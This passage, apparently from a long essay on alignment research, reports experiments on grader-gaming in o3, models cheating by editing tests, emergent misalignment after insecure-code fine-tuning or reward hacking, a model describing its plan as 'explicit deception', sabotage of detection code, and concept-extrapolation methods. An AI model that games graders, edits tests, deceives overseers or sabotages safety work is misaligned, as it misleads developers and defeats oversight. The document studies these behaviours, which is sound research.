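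The procedure also weakened the disposition it was supposed to measure. In a separate test, the three models chose their own authority's option between 67 and 72 per cent of the time before they read the documents, and between 37 and 46 per cent afterwards. They still favoured the right authority over each of the others.

Two models trained by Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing automated tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap in ways of building a list was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. For the one based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, against 2. Redwood had separately judged that the gpt-oss-120b version picked up reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't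 explain why the model also changed how it built lists.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint might have a larger gap only because it recalls the documents better while it works. Among the longest chains of thought in ten of the sets of tasks, the share that mentioned what an authority preferred rose from about 1 to 11 per cent between the early and late checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled these preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But this filter left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses in each of those ten sets, and none in several. When the researchers asked the models directly who preferred what, all four checkpoints did about equally well.

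The documents about the grader may also have seemed more plausible to the late checkpoint. After a lot of automated grading, it might seem more likely that a grader checks quotation marks than that a chief executive cares about them. The researchers asked early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, and the late ratings were slightly lower for every authority. They consider these ratings weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect what it learned in training.

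A third possibility is that a model thinks of graders more readily as it gets better at programming, because graders are a programming concept and users aren't. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers haven't done so.

Together, these explanations could account for part of the pattern, but none accounts for all of it. The trend also comes from one training run of one model, in mostly short tasks. Evidence about newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about a grader. Awareness of a grader doesn't show that the model was trying to please it.

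### Whether this is only inference about context

One critic of the work on metagaming thinks the concept rests on a mistake, because any capable language model will consider where the text it receives came from, just as an exam candidate reads a question with the examiner in mind. On this view, researchers who write an artificial scenario and then object when the model notices that it is artificial are asking it to ignore something true. The model also can't tell which thoughts count as "outside the scenario", because that line exists only in the researchers' heads, and even wondering whether it is supposed to think about the grader is already metagaming.

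One of the researchers replied that the concept of metagaming is loose and needs improving, but still describes something real. When a model facing an ordinary task decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, it is relying on a monitor that isn't mentioned in the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also written that metagaming is not harmful in itself and is probably a generally useful way to reason. They study it because a model would need it to evade oversight, and because good behaviour that depends on being watched may disappear when the model thinks nobody is watching.

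The objection works well against treating every mention of a grader as a fault. It is weaker against the contrastive experiments, which don't penalise either copy of the model for inferring things about its situation. The grader gap measures how the copies act when the grader's preferences conflict with another authority's, and a model can know what the grader prefers without acting on it.

The critic accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but points out that in everyday use the same models seem mostly to do the work they are given, without looking for a hidden answer key. Other users disagree and report fairly regular cheating in long coding jobs. Højmark and colleagues allow for this variation, because they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. An interest in scoring has also had effects outside invented scenarios. *Brief independent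 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

### Whether the principal has changed

Nobody wanted o3 to act for a grader against its users or developer, so in that sense its principals stayed the same throughout training. The experiments show a change in the model's behaviour, but they don't show that its own idea of its principals changed.

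The late checkpoint seems to have distinguished its developer from the grader. In one transcript of the promise test, it wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, but that responses like its own are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked this transcript, so it may not be typical. But a model that had confused the grader with its developer would have had no conflict between their standards to describe.

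A subtler possibility is that the model still tries to serve its developer but changes how it works out what the developer wants. The documents describe the grader as OpenAI's own, and some of the models based on gpt-oss-120b gave it a high priority for that reason. A model might reasonably think that a company's grading program is better evidence of what the company wants than a statement from its executives, much as employees learn more from what earns a promotion than from a list of corporate values. The documents explicitly state that the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, which is evidence against this reading but doesn't rule it out.

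The grader gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might want to avoid being retrained and treat the grader as an obstacle. Both would have a large gap while the grader had power over them, but only the first would have a reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

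## How language models weigh human lives, and how fine-tuning alters it

The experiments on o3 tested whom a model tries to please. Other researchers have asked how much language models value people, regardless of who is instructing the model, and whether further training can change that. Their test questions usually describe everyone involved as a person, so they measure how much weight a model gives to humans but don't test whom it counts as human.

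### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected the preferences of 23 models over 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the two options because some models favour a particular letter.

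They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the recorded choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50 per cent and a large positive gap into a probability near 100. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

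To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes such as a given number of people from one country being saved from a terminal illness. For each country X they fitted a curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of people saved. Two groups have equal value when their utilities are equal, and the ratio of their sizes is the exchange rate. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, one Japanese life came out equal to roughly ten American lives. The model ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly.

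A similar comparison used years of healthy life given to particular individuals. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

Under these formulas, even a mild preference can produce a ten-to-one rate. In an invented case where a is 0.2 for both countries and every outcome has a variance of 0.25, that rate requires a utility gap of only 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. The model would then choose one Japanese person over one American about 74 per cent of the time, and over five Americans about 58 per cent of the time. The rate is extreme mostly because this model's utility rises slowly with the number of people saved. If a were 1, the same gap would make one Japanese life worth about 1.6 American lives.

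### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

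Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question and don't reveal stable preferences. In their wider tests on five models, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

Khan and colleagues' result doesn't show that GPT-4o has no leaning. If it were indifferent, its forced answers should have averaged out to a tie, and they didn't. The model could have given the neutral answer because it values the lives equally, or because training taught it to answer that way whenever someone asks it to compare lives. The researchers also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they tested whether there was a ranking but not whether the ten-to-one figure was right.

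A critic reran the original code and tested a change to its question. The original question asks whether the model would prefer that some people in one group are saved or some people in another, but it doesn't state that the others die. When the critic added that consequence to each option, most of the difference between GPT-4o's valuations of the groups disappeared.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
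|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

With the original wording, the model may be judging which piece of news is better. Suppose it compares a report that someone in Nigeria recovered from malaria with a report that someone in the United States did. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the first report is simply good news, but the second also suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian report while valuing the two people equally.

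One of the original researchers replied that they had meant the question to be about news. They had added the words "who would otherwise die" to check whether differences in health care explained the results, and the rates had hardly changed. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He compared the two sets of results to snap and considered judgements. But if the question is about news, a rate of ten to one doesn't show how much a model values a life in the ordinary sense, and it is a poor guide to what the model would do if its choice decided who lived.

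Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and embedded the questions in programming logs, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is compatible with the critic's result, because the correlation across a varied list of outcomes depends mainly on large differences, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid. A change in the small gap between two countries would barely affect it.

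The ranking of GPT-4o above an ordinary American has a further weakness, because the option representing the model was worded only as "you". In the critic's smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and less still when they went to an AI assistant that wasn't "you". The model may have answered as if "you" meant a human reader, in which case its preference for "you" would only look like selfishness.

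### Later models

A 2025 re-run of the method found large gaps between racial groups in newer models. GPT-5 valued most groups almost equally, but valued white lives about a twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives an eighth as much as black lives and an eighteenth as much as South Asian lives. Grok 4 Fast valued every group almost equally.

The same re-run contains good evidence that wording drives some of these results. Among groups defined by immigration status, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least, although both phrases describe the same people. If the values depended only on the people described, the two would have been similar. It seems more likely that the model was responding to the tone of each phrase, which it could have learned from the kind of writing that uses it.

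*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries also shifts with its deployment context. To test whether the utilities reported by Mazeika and colleagues are more stable, the study had each model compare every pair of 50 outcomes ten times in each order, in five deployment contexts, for a total of 122,500 answers per model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, and they did so in between 48.2 and 100 per cent of cases. Forcing a choice therefore hides much indifference or uncertainty in some models.

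*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) recorded how often each model's decisions in moral dilemmas favoured members of a group and how often they went against them. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for dilemmas that didn't spell out the consequences.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Muslim | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.1 | +7.3 | +2.2 |
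| DeepSeek V3.2 | −8.2 | −2.4 | −15.8 | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.7 | −6.7 | −3.3 | +4.8 | −3.5 |

Many of these differences are within the margins of error, though DeepSeek's result for Hispanic people is too large to dismiss. None of the three models ranks white people last, whereas several models did in the terminal-illness questions. This suggests that a ranking from one kind of question may not hold for another. It doesn't prove that newer models are fairer, because the two methods measure different things.

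### A preference for text written by machines

A model can also disadvantage people without considering who is human. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. They asked models to choose between consumer products, academic papers or films based on descriptions that differed in whether a person or a language model had written them. The models mostly favoured the items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

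The models may have preferred machine-written descriptions because they were better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. Human judges favoured the machine's text less strongly than the models did, which suggests that quality doesn't explain the whole preference. How much it explains depends on who the judges are, since a research assistant choosing between product descriptions may not want what a shopper wants. The researchers and a critic also discussed the suitability of the datasets and the human judges in a published exchange.

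Another explanation is that models favour familiar text. A language model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and it may treat predictable text as good. A model that simply favoured itself should prefer its own writing to other models' writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sorted the study's results by which model wrote the text and which made the choice, and detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. The models appear to share a taste for a style, which is a weaker claim than that they are loyal to machines.

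The harm to people could be the same in either case. A company that used a model to select suppliers would tend to choose those whose proposals a model had written, so a person who wrote her own would lose business. She could avoid this by having a model rewrite her proposal. This also shows that the bias depends on the text, so the study's results can be explained without assuming that the models classified the writers at all.

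### Insecure code

Developers can change a model's stated preferences on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members' profiles drawn from US census data. They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the assembly's votes, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally change the values a model expresses. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about people, ethics or AI. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model gave none. Some answers claimed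 that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users harmful advice. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6 per cent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control experiments that narrow down the cause. The effect didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. It also didn't appear when the examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for educational purposes, which made supplying it helpful. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

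The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming. Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o, however, answered most questions normally. The word "emergent" refers to this unplanned spread from a narrow task to general behaviour.

### Cheating in training, with and without permission

Insecure code is an artificial training set that no developer would use for a product. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, looked for the same spread in more realistic training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments Anthropic uses for its own models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. A typical cheat makes the program exit in a way that the tests record as a success.

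The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

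One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in almost every case, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the model's training text, which often links cheating with bad intentions. When the model cheats against its instructions, training strengthens both the cheating and the other traits the model associates with cheaters. Permission weakens that link because cheating is no longer a sign of bad intentions if the instructions allow it.

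This result closely matches the control with educational code. In both, the output stayed the same, but the surrounding text meant that producing it was no longer a betrayal, and most of the wider effect disappeared.

Inoculation may work less well than it appears to. A model trained with a special instruction could learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction or something like it. It would then behave well in tests without the instruction, even though it could still misbehave. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, raises this problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A developer who uses such a method should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on ordinary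 ones.

### Category, weight or character

Fine-tuning of this kind may have changed which things a model counts as human, how much it values humans, or what sort of character it plays.

The least likely explanation for these outputs is that fine-tuning changed whom the model counts as human or as its user. A model that writes that AI should enslave humans expresses hostility to humans while still using the word in its normal sense. The model also gave its harmful advice to the user who had asked for advice, so it had no trouble identifying the user. These experiments found nothing like the narrow definition of "human" used by Asimov's Solarian robots, although they weren't designed to look for it.

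If a model came to value human welfare less, that would explain the hostile statements and the bad advice. It is less clear why training on flawed code should have this effect only when the user hadn't asked for flaws, or why permission to cheat on a programming task should protect people who have nothing to do with the task. Valuing human welfare less also wouldn't by itself lead a model to sabotage research or pretend to share its developers' aims.

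A change of character fits these details better. During its initial training, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, and later training makes it answer as one helpful assistant. Examples in which the assistant secretly harms its user are evidence that the assistant is some other kind of character, and a model that takes on that character would be hostile in conversation and dishonest at work. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, supports this explanation. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns associated with misaligned characters. The pattern with the strongest control over the effect was linked to toxic characters, and changing its strength made misaligned answers more or less common.

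*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier safety training. The two accounts may partly describe the same process, since the helpful assistant is a product of that earlier training. But if any further fine-tuning eroded that training, fine-tuning on secure code should have had a similar effect, and it didn't.

Fine-tuning on insecure code could change a model's character, the weight it gives human lives, or both, since a malicious character presumably cares less about people. Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring the model's exchange rates between human lives and other goods before and after fine-tuning, with the deaths stated in each option. If the rates changed only when the model also sounded malicious, its character would be the likelier cause. If they changed in a model that was otherwise polite, honest and helpful,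 fine-tuning would have altered how much it values people in a way that ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal.

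## Extending the concept of a human to new cases

Everyone in those test questions was clearly a person. A deployed system may also encounter an uploaded mind, a patient in stasis or something nobody has thought of, and will have to decide how to treat it. Several methods try to keep that decision close to what the system's designers would endorse, by having the system ask or act cautiously. These methods all depend on the system considering at least one roughly correct concept of a human.

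### Asking when the rules disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for detecting when the training data don't settle how to classify a new case, so that the system can ask a person. Neural networks don't do this by default, because they tend to be overconfident.

One approach, KWIK learning (short for "knows what it knows"), starts with a set of candidate rules. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels it has received so far. If all the remaining rules classify a new case the same way, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it outputs the symbol ⊥ and a person supplies the label.

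Suppose the care robot in the hospital example starts with three possible rules for what counts as human: having a human-shaped body, being made of human cells, or having a mind like a person's. All 200 patients on its ward fit all three. The rules give different answers for a dish of human cells, so the robot asks, and the answer "not human" eliminates the rule about cells. The same answer about a mannequin then eliminates the rule about bodies. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a robot that starts with N rules, one of them correct, needs at most N − 1 questions. After two questions, this robot has only the rule about minds left, so it counts uploads as human without asking.

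The robot's designers may not agree. Suppose they meant to count only beings with all three features, a rule the robot never considered. If the robot had met an upload first, they would have said it was not human, which would have eliminated the rule about minds. The dish would then have eliminated the rule about cells, and the robot would have counted mannequins as human. In either order, the robot ends up with a single wrong rule and no reason to ask again.

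KWIK learning's useful guarantees hold only if one of the starting rules is correct. Taylor and colleagues mention a version that relaxes this assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the rules are linear. The efficient algorithms known in 2016 covered only simple sets of rules.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. This isn't enough where a single error could be disastrous. The method also assumes that new cases come from much the same source as old ones, which stops being true when people react to the system. For example, an army that learns of a tank detector may start to disguise its tanks.

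### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that must make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 of them and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that fits these examples may include tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The narrowest rule includes only the 10,000 originals, which the AI can't copy exactly, so it makes nothing. A conservative concept lies between the two and leads the AI to make fairly ordinary screwdrivers.

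Nobody had a dependable way to train one. A second network could reject anything it can tell apart from the originals, but it might then reject every new screwdriver because the AI lacks the originals' exact shade of paint. The designers could instead compare objects only on their important features, but the network that extracts those features will have odd cases of its own. A third option is to build on ambiguity identification and accept only the unambiguously positive cases, which under the care robot's three rules are the 200 patients.

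Whether a narrow or a wide concept of "human" is safer depends on the instruction. A system told to create happy people should use a narrow concept, so that it doesn't make smiling mannequins instead, but one told never to harm people should use a wide concept, because a narrow one could exclude a patient in stasis. A designer who wants to give both instructions therefore needs two concepts of a human, or one concept with a separate "doubtful" class that each instruction treats differently.

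Search can still find ways around a narrow concept of a human. A system that needs something that satisfies all its rules for being human could produce a body of human cells controlled by a program that imitates conversation. Whether this counts as human depends on how well the rule about minds distinguishes imitation from a real mind.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to rewards. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so a robot should treat it as evidence of what she wants in those situations, rather than assume it captures what she wants everywhere.

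The method takes the written reward, the environment she wrote it for and a range of possible true rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ records features of the robot's path, such as how much grass it crosses, and w gives the value of each feature. Let v be the weights she wrote and φ_v the average features of the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it followed them. The probability that her true weights are w is then

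P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ_v) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability of those weights beforehand and β is how good she is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ_u) over every set of weights u she could have written. Dividing by it stops weights that score every path highly from looking probable for that reason alone.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whichever reward she writes. Changing the lava weight then changes neither exp(β w·φ_v) nor Z(w), so her reward provides no information about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

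The system must then account for the uncertainty when it plans. In an invented example, each step loses the robot 1 point, and crossing a patch of lava scores −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The route through the lava takes 5 steps and the detour takes 9. On average the lava route scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. In the worst case the lava route scores −15, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of possible reward weights. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the possible weights.

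The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the simpler versions, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers per square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The designer's intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

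Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. Robots that used their method entered it less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even without a sensor reading for lava. The method worked nearly as well as in the simpler versions when the designer had fitted her reward directly to the 50 numbers. All the approaches did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier often labelled at least one lava square as a target.

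The same could happen with people. If a perception system gives the planner only the label "person" or "object", the planner may have no indication that a case was doubtful. Passing on the raw observations, or at least the classifier's uncertainty, would allow the planner to act cautiously in such cases.

In another version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. Some new squares looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other. A literal robot might go to those squares, but the cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

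A robot this cautious avoids whatever it hasn't seen, so it will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Its behaviour also depends on what counts as a score of zero. If staying at the starting point always scores zero, a very uncertain robot will try to stay there. The method needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards it considers. The experiments used only linear rewards on small maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions.

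### Rival extensions of a concept

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes concept extrapolation as extending a concept across the break that model splintering causes. To teach "human", designers would label all the people now alive as human. They could add harder examples, such as apes, which are not human but are closer to human than ants are. The system would generate several ways to extend the label, then either ask the designers which one they meant or choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them.

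Sometimes there is only one sensible way to extend a concept to a new case. A car in a new colour is still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the quantity that physicists define or to the sensation of feeling hot or cold. "Human" may also have several sensible extensions, since a mind upload would continue a person's thoughts but not her body.

A system can't list every possible extension of a concept, so it needs some way to choose which to consider. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another. Images of two zeros are labelled "zero" and images of two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could classify the images by any curve in either digit. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one would be a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate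 features. Images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another would suggest a different split.

The unlabelled data therefore help determine which distinctions the system can draw. Seeing mannequins gives a hospital robot a reason to distinguish bodies from minds, but it may have no reason to distinguish a mind from a living brain if it has never encountered or read about an upload, a human mind running on a computer.

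*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes two related methods for training models to rely on different features. One trains a collection of networks and penalises them when their gradients align, which pushes them towards different features. The other, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and penalises the outputs for sharing information about the unlabelled data. Given labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, one output might learn to recognise the animals and another the ground. A person then chooses between the outputs. An ordinary ensemble would average its models' answers, which could hide their disagreement.

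### Happy people and videos of happy people

Suppose designers train an AI on videos of happy people. Let R1 be the number of happy people and R2 the number of videos of happy people. The training data always fit R2 perfectly. Armstrong says he hasn't proved it, but he expects a system with a good model of the world to find R1 as well, because real human happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would.

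If the AI can't ask which reward its designers meant, it could maximise a cautious mixture,

R = log(R1) + log(R2)

In an invented case, it has 1,000,000 units of resources. Making one person happy takes 1,000 units and making a video takes 1. If it spends x units on people, then

R = log(x / 1,000) + log(1,000,000 − x)

One more unit spent on people raises the first term by about 1/x and lowers the second by about 1/(1,000,000 − x). The two effects balance when x is 500,000.

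| What the AI maximises | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| R1 + R2 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| log(R1) + log(R2) | 500 | 500,000 |
| R1 | 1,000 | 0 |

A simple sum fails because videos require so few resources. Summing logarithms fixes this, since log(x / 1,000) equals log(x) − log(1,000) and the factor of 1,000 becomes a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Each candidate gets half the resources, regardless of how many it needs per unit of reward. The logarithm also falls without limit as a candidate's reward approaches zero, so the AI can't abandon either candidate completely.

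But half the resources still go on videos that nobody wanted. With 20 equally weighted candidates, the correct one would get only 5 per cent. Weighting the candidates by their probability would reduce the waste, because a candidate with a weight of 0.99 gets 99 per cent of the resources if the weights add up to one. The AI would then need evidence for the weights, and the training videos can't provide evidence that favours people over videos.

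### Repairing CoinRun

A cautious mixture wastes less when one plan can satisfy both candidates. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can collect the coin on its way to the right. Armstrong, a co-founder of the British company Aligned AI, and four colleagues used this game to test the company's method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). They wanted to fix agents that had learned to run to the right, without giving them any reward in the new levels.

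The researchers first trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

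A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For another agent, a person looked at two images, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and picked the one with the correct goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right.

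| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over simple program, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that the last gain is more than four times the ordinary agent's. In absolute terms, one human choice and some practice raised the success rate by about 12.6 percentage points over ordinary training, but the agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained directly on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to know how many of those misses were due to the difficulty of the levels. Individual runs suggest that the agent's goal had changed. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the repaired agent turned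 back for the coin.

The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reports that the company had applied for a patent and had just raised money at a valuation of $24 million. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many new levels, and that the company hoped eventually to need none before the first unfamiliar case. This matters because a car can't wait for 25 examples when it meets an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian.

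If designers know which feature to vary, varying it during training is a simpler remedy. Shah and colleagues placed coins at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. ACE would be more useful if nobody had noticed that the coin was always in the same place, provided the new data revealed it.

CoinRun is also a favourable test, because the two goals are easy to tell apart and a person can judge them from pictures. A language model could describe its candidate goals in words, which might make it easier to ask about harder cases. It could also draw on concepts already present in human writing. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a post on using written principles to train language models, argues that a short phrase such as "harmless and ethical" can refer to many such concepts. The post also praises the AI company Anthropic for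 explaining its model's principles, since the explanations may help the model extend those principles to new cases. The CoinRun scores don't test whether these methods work.

### Questions, refusals and cases nobody notices

All of these methods need a way to detect that a case is new. For example, a hospital robot might make 10,000 classifications a day, 10 of which involve something new. If its detector flagged 90 per cent of the new cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, the robot would send staff about 109 questions a day, about 100 of them unnecessary, and miss one new case.

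Making the detector less sensitive would save the staff time, but the robot would miss more new cases. The robot could handle flagged cases cautiously without asking, but then it would also be hesitant in about 100 ordinary cases a day. If caution means refusing to act, some of those patients might wait for medicine they need.

One critic expects the problem to shrink as AI improves, because a system able to do science must already notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence and look for an experiment to separate them. It could do the same when "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its training, or ask a person which was meant. But this would help only if the system treated its goal as something it could be wrong about. An agent whose training had made it go right might notice the ambiguity and still go right.

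Another critic thinks detecting a conflict between two versions of a concept is easier than knowing what to do about it. A person can choose between two pictures from a game, but nobody knows how to write code that lets her choose between two complicated abstractions inside a network. An AI that wanted to know what people meant could find its own way to ask. Designers would then depend on that motive being sound, and couldn't use the AI's questions to check it.

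### Freezing the definition

Even if a robot asks about every doubtful case, people still have to decide the answers. They could try to settle the definition of a human before the system becomes powerful and forbid any later change.

Counting only people now alive and their ordinary descendants as human would limit what an optimiser could gain by creating new beings, and would keep such beings from influencing the system. If a system is scored on the share of humans who are satisfied, and 60 of the 100 people it looks after are satisfied, its score is 0.6. Creating 900 beings who were content with anything, and who counted as human, would raise the score to 0.96 without helping any of the other 40 people. In a more troubling case, somebody engineers a humanlike race that strongly wants to be enslaved but doesn't enjoy it. A system that served people's wishes would enslave them if it counted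 them as human.

Freezing the wording of a definition of "human" doesn't settle which cases it covers. Somebody would still have to decide whether a child with edited genes was an "ordinary descendant", or whether a person now alive was still the same person after being uploaded. A ban on revising the definition would make mistakes harder to correct without removing the need for judgement. It also wouldn't stop the system from changing existing people until they were easier to satisfy.

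### Letting it change

The history of moral ideas gives a reason to allow the concept of a human to be revised. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong points out that the phrase "all men are created equal" eventually helped to support votes for women, though its writers hadn't intended this. He sees the path from one to the other as fairly direct, and as a successful extension of a moral concept. A machine that kept to the original writers' understanding of political equality would have gone on excluding women. People now might be making a similar mistake about uploads or greatly altered humans, who could think and suffer much as we do.

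This example looks safer in hindsight than it is. We approve of the extension partly because we hold the values it helped to produce. Another series of small changes could have terrible results and still look reasonable to whoever made them. Asimov's two Georges, for example, concluded through steps that seemed reasonable to them that a robot was the fittest human being. Armstrong accepts that moral concepts can also extend badly, and says that no theory guarantees either success or failure.

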